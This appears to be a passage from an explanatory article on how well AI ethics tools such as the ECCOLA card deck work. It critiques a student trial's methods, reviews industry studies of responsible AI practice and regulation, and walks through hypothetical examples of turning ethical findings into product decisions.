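| **Passed the independence test** | 69.9% | 46.5% |

The best evidence that ECCOLA can change requirements is that the ECCOLA teams wrote about people twice as often as the other teams, although both groups produced roughly 20 stories per team.

The figure for security is harder to explain, because one of the four cards covered security, yet the ECCOLA teams wrote no more stories about it than the control teams did. The researchers found no increase on the themes of the other cards either. They suggest that these subjects may already be familiar to software developers. If so, cards on less familiar subjects, such as redress, could have had more effect, but the trial did not include them.

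The researchers nevertheless concluded that the ECCOLA teams gave more thought to ethics. That conclusion depends on treating a story about people as a sign of ethical thinking, which is doubtful. For example, "As a tenant, I want larger buttons, so that I can report a repair faster" is mainly about a person but is an ordinary usability request. The large gap in usability stories suggests that many of the extra stories may have been of this kind. The research group later stopped treating a focus on people as necessary for an ethical story.

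The difference in quality is smaller than it looks. The average ECCOLA story passed about 3.6 of the six INVEST tests (a score of 60.7%), compared with 3.2 in the control group. If the overall score is a simple average of the tests, about half of the gap comes from the independence test, which is poorly suited to ethical requirements. The ECCOLA stories did worse on only one test, whether a story is valuable to buyers or users.

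The students also tracked which stories they had built. Halme and colleagues report that the teaching staff judged that teams had put high-quality, people-centred stories into their systems. This is a step towards evidence of a changed product, but the paper does not compare how many such stories the two groups built, so it is unclear whether the deck made the difference.

### Other explanations for the trial's results

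Halme and colleagues mention that the ECCOLA teams, unlike the other group, had a lecture on ethical frameworks as well as the cards. The extra stories about people might therefore have come from the lecture, the cards or both. A company that uses the deck without the training may not get the same result.

Prior experience is another possible explanation. The groups had similar experience of software development, but the ECCOLA students had more experience with agile work and Scrum. User stories are a standard agile tool, so these students may already have been better at writing them. This could explain the INVEST scores more easily than the focus on people, because people who practise Scrum learn how to write a story but not what it should be about.

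The students may also have guessed what their teachers wanted. A team given a lecture on ethics and a card about privacy could reasonably assume that their teachers would like stories about people. That effect might disappear in a company where the product owner mostly praises people for finishing on time.

The scoring could also have been biased. Two teachers scored the stories, each taking the same number of teams from both groups, and then one researcher scored them all. The even split kept a strict teacher from marking down one group more than the other, but scorers who knew which teams used ECCOLA and expected them to do better could still have favoured them. The researchers do not report hiding this information from the scorers. They could have reduced the problem by having someone else remove the team names and shuffle the stories, though a story that mentioned a card's subject might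 still have revealed that its team used ECCOLA.

The cards may still have had an effect. The next trial could easily fix most of these problems, for example by giving both groups the same lecture.

### How much information 298 stories contain

Stories from the same team tend to be similar. If one member has a blind brother, her team might write six stories about screen readers. A researcher who counted these as six separate pieces of evidence would be too confident, because all six come from one person's concern.

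Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which depends on the number of stories per team and on the intra-team correlation, a measure of how alike a team's stories are. At a correlation of 0, two stories from the same team are no more alike than two from different teams, and at 1, all of a team's stories are effectively identical.

Design effect = 1 + (stories per team − 1) × correlation

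The teams averaged 19.9 stories. The trial's published results do not give the correlation, so the following calculation assumes a modest value of 0.1:

1 + 18.9 × 0.1 ≈ 2.9

Dividing 298 by 2.9 gives about 103, so the trial contains roughly as much information as 103 unrelated stories would. If the correlation were 0.3, that number would drop to about 45.

The main result holds under the milder assumption, a correlation of 0.1. The measured gap in stories about people is 30 percentage points, and the true gap would then probably lie between 10 and 50 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the range extends down to about zero. Anyone with the original data could calculate the actual correlation and determine whether the result holds.

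The result for security is also uncertain, even though the two percentages are identical. Even under the milder assumption, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the card could have caused an increase that the trial missed. The trial found no sign of an effect on the cards' own themes, but it was too small to rule one out.

The INVEST scores cannot be corrected in the same way, because the correction requires knowing how much the scores varied between teams. If one or two excellent teams raised the ECCOLA average, a gap of 7.5 points could easily be due to chance.

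### Later studies of ethical user stories

Halme and colleagues followed the trial with a second student study. Twenty-seven students from the trial, working alone, wrote 137 stories about an imaginary system, some with ECCOLA and some without. Five evaluators judged 54 of the stories to be ethical.

The evaluators called a story ethical if it dealt with something in ECCOLA. That definition is reasonable for a project that uses the deck, but it is a poor test of whether the deck works, because people who have just read the cards will write stories that match them. If a student without the deck raised an important problem that ECCOLA leaves out, her story would not count as ethical. Halme and colleagues also do not report how many of the 54 stories came from each group, because they wanted to find out what makes a story ethical.

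The harbour project brought the method into industry. Fifty-one people from companies and research institutes took part in the workshops that led to its 254 stories, and each discussion group included a researcher who knew ECCOLA.

On the scale of results, the harbour project reached the level of changed requirements, since the stories were meant for a real system. But it had no comparison group, and because the researchers helped, it is difficult to say what the companies would have produced with the cards alone. Engineers discussing passenger data with an ethics researcher in the room might well have raised privacy without a card. Future work still has to establish whether the developers built what the stories described.

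### Why most evaluations stop at usability

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) analysed 37 publications about 27 tools, including software toolkits, documentation templates and workshop guides. They distinguished usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (whether using it causes the intended change in a particular setting). Most of the evaluations dealt with usability, which was also the main focus of the tests by ECCOLA's makers.

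Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, and only two of those investigated it. Both examined the "initial effectiveness" of a workshop guide, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. The third asserted that its guide was effective. The fourth said only that user-focused measures capture just part of what makes a project succeed.

Researchers may have tested the effectiveness of more than these two tools. Berman and colleagues found 243 candidates and selected 27 for variety, so their sample cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole field. They searched only public documents and finished in December 2022. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) is a more recent review, covering half a decade of empirical research on company practice.

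Usability is still worth testing, since an unused deck helps nobody, but making a tool easier to use can make it less effective. In one evaluation that Berman and colleagues describe, researchers compared an automated tool with an interactive one. The automated tool saved time, but the researchers warned that its users might understand less because they explored less. Letting ECCOLA teams pick their own cards may have the same drawback.

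Many evaluations also ask people to work alone. A typical participant follows a tutorial and then tries a software toolkit on a public dataset, such as one drawn from the 1994 US census. This can show that she understands the tool, but not what happens when she presents the result to a manager who wants to launch soon. Some newer tools are designed for groups, such as *AI LEGO* (2025), which is meant to help people in different roles work together early in the design process.

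Studies of other decks and question sheets fit the same pattern. The 40 students who found the RE4AI guide practical and the 30 designers who commented on the values cards were judging usability. The interviews about the Data Ethics Canvas went further and asked people what had resulted from using it at work, but interviews depend on people noticing a change and attributing it to the right cause. The experiment with one-page impact assessments had a proper comparison and measured what readers did. It showed that a shorter document helps people communicate about a system, but the system itself did not change.

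### Evidence on assurance cases

Assurance cases have been used for longer than ethics cards, and some of the evidence about them concerns effects on people. Risk appeared to fall in the offshore oil and gas industry after safety cases became compulsory, but the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft missed a fatal fault.

Neither example gives a success rate. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many accidents would have happened without safety cases, which is hard to estimate because serious accidents are rare. Suppose there is normally one serious accident a year per 100 platforms, and safety cases halve that rate. If researchers followed 200 platforms with safety cases and 200 without for ten years, they would expect 10 accidents in the first group and 20 in the second. Even if safety cases had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

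Ethics cases are also hard to evaluate because some of the harms they address leave no record. An inspector can count explosions and gas leaks, but not patients who feel unable to refuse an automated call. Other harms can be measured. The council could record how long tenants on each estate wait for urgent repairs, and check whether the gap between estates shrinks after the team writes an ethics case.

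A team that uses PRAISE voluntarily also has no regulator who can refuse its case, so the offshore results may not apply to it. In the study of Dora, the hospital telephone assistant, the group proposed adjustments but reported no resulting change to the product.

### What a better trial would look like

Berman and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from education and medicine, where researchers have long had to test new practices in busy, changeable settings. For example, the US Department of Education runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which assesses the quality of studies on teaching methods so that schools can see which results to trust.

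Difference-in-differences, a method borrowed from other fields, compares how much two groups change. Suppose a large company has 20 teams building AI products and gives a card deck to ten of them. Outside testers, who do not know which teams have the deck, run the same fairness and privacy checks on every product before the cards arrive and again six months later.

| Share of checks passed | Before | After six months | Change |
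|---|---|---|---|
| **Teams with the deck** | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| **Teams without it** | 45% | 55% | +10 points |

A company that looked only at the teams with the deck would credit the cards with a 20-point improvement, while one that compared the two groups only at the end would credit them with five points. The better estimate is 10 points, which is the 20-point improvement minus the 10 points that the teams without the deck gained anyway, perhaps because of a new privacy law. This assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the deck, which is more plausible if the company chose the ten teams by lottery.

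The test would measure whether products changed, which would be stronger evidence than the student trials could provide. It would also have some problems familiar from education research. A developer who moves to another team halfway through will take her habits with her, just as a pupil may change classes during a study. Agile teams also change how they work from month to month. The deck, at least, should stay the same throughout, which it did not in the course with 27 teams.

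Researchers should recruit more teams before they collect more stories from each. If stories from the same team have a correlation of 0.1, 300 stories from 60 teams would contain about as much information as 214 unrelated ones, twice as much as the Jyväskylä trial got from almost the same number of stories. Finding 60 teams is expensive, so several companies or universities might have to run such a trial together.

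A council with a single team cannot run such a trial, but it can still measure its own product. Before the first card session, the team could put the same 100 repair requests through the ranking in four languages, count how many change priority depending on the language, and repeat the test a few months later. If the count only falls from 18 to 17, the team's discussions have not yet made much difference to the ranking. If it falls to two, equally urgent requests will get more equal treatment, though the team will not know how much the cards contributed.

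## What it takes for a finding to change the product

A team can find a real problem, describe it accurately and still release the product unchanged. Studies of people who build AI describe four recurring obstacles. The team may have no time to fix the problem, nobody may be responsible for it, the people who found it may be unable to delay the release, or fixing it may cost the company money. A card deck or an ethics case does little about any of these by itself.

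### Time, ownership, authority and revenue

Most of the early evidence comes from interviews and workshops. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) draws on 14 interviews and then 27 workshops, with a total of 48 people from 12 technology companies. In the workshops, participants criticised and revised a draft fairness checklist.

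Fairness work at these companies depended on individuals who cared about it and had to fit it around their deadlines. "I get paid to go fast," one participant said, adding that competitors released something every week. Another said that a team with more priorities than time first drops whatever is not part of an official process. There was also no set time for raising concerns, so one person said they had to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Some feared that speaking up would harm their careers.

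Participants thought a checklist could help by making questions about fairness a normal part of the job. One said that once their company had a list of accessibility checks, a single person could ask for a review, and teams that used to release products with accessibility faults began to hold them back. This is one person's recollection, and Madaio and colleagues had not yet tried their own checklist with working teams. Other participants expected managers to reward teams for looking fair, which would encourage people to rush through the checklist.

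The question of ownership comes up most clearly in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which draws on interviews from late 2019. The 26 interviewees, from 19 organisations, worked on responsible AI, the usual industry name for work on fairness, transparency and similar concerns. Eleven did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs. When one interviewee raised a new issue, colleagues asked, "Whose job is this?" Volunteers struggled to get credit in their performance reviews, because companies mostly judged people on what brought in revenue. Some therefore described their findings in terms of clicks, new users or the cost of a scandal.

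Rakova and colleagues also presented their early results at a conference workshop. Several groups there wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. The interviewees had often recommended one another, and 21 of the 26 worked in the United States, so the numbers may not apply to the industry as a whole.

A conflict with revenue is the hardest obstacle to remove. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them about their ethical concerns at work. They found that a concern was harder to resolve the more of the business it called into question. An engineer who reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes got a prompt investigation. Another, at a payday lender, objected to the lending itself but saw no point in telling the founders,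 since the only remedy was to close the company.

Other objections fell between these extremes and concerned a single feature or product. For example, one engineer's boss wanted an app to track employees' locations, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. Engineers who needed the salary or had insecure immigration status had less freedom to object. The participants chose to take part because they had concerns, so the study cannot show how common such conflicts are. Widder and colleagues concluded that people who already recognise a problem need more power to resolve it, including by acting together.

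Few tools help with that. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that most presented ethics as technical work for individual technical staff. Many also urged them to involve a wider group, but few explained how to do so, or what to do when somebody more powerful disagrees.

### What newer studies confirm and revise

These studies are now several years old, and companies have changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 studies of practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, people often discovered unfairness by chance. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and, in some companies, performance targets that include good documentation. Checklists have also become more common in daily work. The review cites *Tinker, Tailor,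 Configure, Customize*, in which Madaio, Chen and colleagues observed data scientists and product managers adapting a fairness checklist to their own tools and routines.

The old obstacles remain, however. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Leaders push back when the work costs money or delays a launch, and start-ups find it especially hard to make room for it. More people now have the job of finding problems, but many of them still cannot require a fix. Some companies have set up review boards, but these are fairly rare and often lack clear authority.

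The review is better evidence of what practitioners experience than of which remedies work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Most of the studies concerned older kinds of machine learning, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to companies building generative AI.

Smaller recent sources are consistent with this. The people interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said that incentives, competition and deadlines set the limits of ethical action. According to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half of 421 developers surveyed in 2024 had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer.

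Some people never raise a problem at all. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, researchers spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings at an organisation that already had a governance team, templates and training. Responsible AI (RAI) came up once, in passing, in the project meetings they attended. One data scientist filled in the template section on data sources, which she needed for her own work, but skipped the section on fairness. Another team completed its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

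The researchers then tested whether vivid stories would engage such people. In one story, maintenance software delays repairs to a lift because hardly anyone uses it, and eventually traps the disabled employee who depends on it. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read stories like this about their own kind of system spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones. That should produce more findings, but the team would still have the same deadline and the same manager when deciding whether to act on them.

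### The deployment model for ECCOLA

In 2021, Antikainen and colleagues proposed a deployment model for ECCOLA that goes part of the way towards turning notes into decisions. Everyone uses tokens to rank the cards, and the group then charts the result as its target. The team uses the cards in its sprints as usual. Someone, such as the product manager, watches for events that should reopen the priorities, like a new regulation. The team also records its decisions and who approved them.

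Later, the group compares everyone's scores for each card with that target. A large gap leads to closer ethical analysis or to the company's usual risk management process. The product then either counts as "sufficiently ethical" or goes back for redesign. Antikainen and colleagues suggest that an organisation could use the same process to assess a system it is considering buying.

Sending a product back is the step that would put a finding into effect, but it is the least developed. The model has no pass mark for the whole product and no rule for who decides when people disagree. The average scores, like the token totals, can also hide one person's serious objection.

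The model is conceptual. It draws heavily on the first author's 24 years in the technology business, and its sample chart is for an imaginary product. Antikainen and colleagues write that ECCOLA works even if nobody enforces its use, but they cite the study of students who had to use RESOLVEDD. That study gives little reason to expect that teams will keep using ECCOLA voluntarily.

### A working arrangement for each finding

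An organisation can deal with the four obstacles more directly by agreeing in advance what happens to a finding. The arrangement below has six parts:

| Part | What the organisation does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Named owner** | Gives the finding to one person with the staff or budget to deal with it | Everyone thinks it is somebody else's job |
| **Backlog item** | Writes the work as a requirement with a test | Work outside the backlog never gets any time |
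| **Release condition** | Decides before the test which result would hold back the release | A launch date makes any result look good enough |
| **Escalation route** | Names a senior person who must settle disputes by a deadline and can delay the release | The people who found the problem lack authority |
| **Written reason for accepting a risk** | Has the decision-maker sign the reason and set an end date | The organisation quietly puts money first |
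| **Review after launch** | Compares what happened with what the team expected | Some faults appear only in real use |

Most of these parts resemble what practitioners asked for in the studies above, and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* recommends checks before launch, clear responsibility and escalation routes. The evidence for them is mostly practitioners' experience, because few researchers have run experiments.

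The owner should usually be a manager. *Implementing AI Ethics* (2023) describes a similar top-down chain in which executives express ethical concerns as business risks, middle managers interpret them and development teams do the work. A finding from a card session has to go up the same chain before anyone can fund the work.

#### One finding from discovery to review

Suppose the council's team is eight weeks from launching its system for ranking repair requests. During a discussion of ECCOLA's redress card, a housing officer asks what happens when a repair doesn't last. A developer checks and finds that the system treats a repeat report as a new request, so a tenant whose boiler fails again two days after the engineer's visit would go to the back of the queue for heating repairs.

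The repairs manager becomes the owner because she has a budget and can change how her officers work. The product owner adds a backlog item: "Given a repair that fails within 28 days, when the tenant reports the fault again, then the request keeps its original date." They also agree not to release the system until it recognises at least 95 repeat reports in a test on 100 repeat reports of lost heating from last winter.

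Four weeks later, it recognises 82. Many tenants wrote "boiler broken" the first time and "radiators cold" the second, and the system does not connect the two. The developers need another two months to fix this, and the council would have to keep its old software until then, at a cost of £18,000 a month.

The repairs manager wants to launch on time, and the product owner objects that the system has failed its test. Without an escalation route, the manager would probably win because she is more senior. Under the council's rules, the dispute goes to the head of housing, who has three working days to decide. He is also responsible for the budget, so the rules let the tenants' association send him its views in writing.

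The council gets about 30 heating reports a day in winter. An officer can look up the repair history of each address in two minutes, which would take an hour a day in total. The head of housing lets the launch go ahead if an officer does this until the developers have fixed the system. He decides not to pay for the same check on minor faults, and signs this note:

"Until 31 January, some tenants who report a minor fault twice will lose their place in the queue. I accept this because waiting for the fix would cost £36,000 and these repairs do not affect safety. The tenants' association disagrees. If the fix is late, officers will check these reports too."

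The end date matters because a temporary risk can easily become permanent after launch, once the developers have moved on to other work.

Six weeks after launch, the repairs manager reviews the records. Tenants have made 252 repeat reports of lost heating. The system missed 45 of them, and the officers caught 43 of those. The other two arrived on Sundays, when nobody was checking, and one of those tenants went nine days without heating. The manager arranges a Sunday check. In mid-January the developers finish the fix, which recognises 97 of 100 new reports.

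The release condition did not stop the launch, but it forced a named person to make a decision and pay for a safeguard. The council should also count how often it launches a system that has failed a condition, because if it always does, the conditions have no real effect.

A start-up with three founders has no senior manager to settle a dispute. It could ask an outside adviser or an important customer to settle it, but neither can easily stop a release. Researchers have not yet settled how to give such companies workable accountability.

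### Where law and standards add force

Practitioners often point to regulation when they need support from their managers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that even the prospect of a new law can lead companies to create jobs and policies for responsible AI. Managers may take a concern they could otherwise ignore more seriously if the problem could keep the product off the market.

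The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including software for screening job applicants. The supplier of such software must manage risks throughout the system's life and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, examine the data for bias, keep technical documents and logs, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after release. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

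These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. A company that waits until the last month will find it hard to reconstruct why it chose its training data two years earlier.

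Even then, suppliers of most high-risk systems outside biometrics, including recruitment software, will be able to release them without an outside check. They may assess their own compliance, although the authorities can investigate later.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting failures. An outside body can certify that a company meets these requirements. The certificate covers only how the company manages AI, so it does not establish that a particular product is fair or complies with the AI Act. A second international standard, ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society. Both standards are voluntary unless a customer or contract requires them.

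ECCOLA and PRAISE can supply some of the material for this work. A dated card can record when a team noticed a risk and what it did next. An ethics case can connect the risk to a test and describe the harm that remains, which would be useful in an impact assessment. Neither establishes compliance, because a team could write a thorough PRAISE case for its recruitment software and still lack the logs the Act requires.

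Good records can also count against a company. A card that reads "Known problem, no action" is evidence that the company knew about the problem. This may tempt teams to write less, especially if their managers only look at the cards after something goes wrong. A signed reason for accepting the risk is easier to defend than a bare note, if the reason is good.

Legal duties can also produce paperwork with little effect. Legal scholars call this "symbolic compliance", and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* warns that it may already be emerging in responsible AI. For example, American employers responded to anti-discrimination law partly by setting up formal personnel procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of care even where the underlying practices had not changed. The review suggests that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted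 on the risks they found. The council could answer such a request with its backlog item, the failed test and the signed note.

### A trial that a company could run

A company with enough teams can test whether a tool changes its products. Suppose it has 24 teams and wants to try ECCOLA. It randomly divides them into three groups of eight, and a new group starts using the cards every three months. Every team eventually gets the deck, so managers may accept this trial more readily than one that leaves out half the teams.

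All 24 teams should have the same rules for owners, release conditions and escalation before any of them gets the cards. If a team got the cards and the rules on the same day, the company could not tell which had caused any change.

The first thing to count is changed requirements, meaning backlog items that a team adds, removes or rewrites because of the system's effect on people. The results might look like this:

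| Quarter | Groups with the cards | Changes per team with the cards | Changes per team without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | None | – | 2 |
| **2** | A | 5 | 3 |
| **3** | A and B | 6 | 4 |
| **4** | A, B and C | 7 | – |

Between the first and third quarters, teams with the cards gained four changes each and teams still waiting for them gained two, so the cards account for about two of the four. The fourth quarter adds little to this estimate because no teams are still waiting to serve as a comparison. The company should calculate the uncertainty of the result by team rather than by requirement, since requirements from the same team tend to be alike.

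A team that knows somebody is counting its requirements can write ten trivial ones in an afternoon. The company should therefore have outside raters judge how much each change would matter to the people affected. Somebody first removes team names, dates and references to cards from the requirements, then shuffles them. Two raters score each requirement separately. A tester then checks whether the change reached the product.

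The company should also record whether each product was released as planned, with conditions, late or not at all, and why. These decisions matter more than backlog items, but too few are likely to change for reliable statistics. If each team releases once a quarter, there will be 96 releases in a year, and if an ethical finding alters one in 20, about five will change. Someone can still interview the people involved in all five and ask what would have happened without the cards.

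After the fourth quarter, the company makes the deck optional and managers stop asking about it. Six months later, the company checks which teams still use it and counts the changed requirements again. If teams have stopped using the cards but still make as many useful changes, they may have learned to ask the questions without them. If teams still hold card sessions but no longer make useful changes, the company should cancel the sessions.
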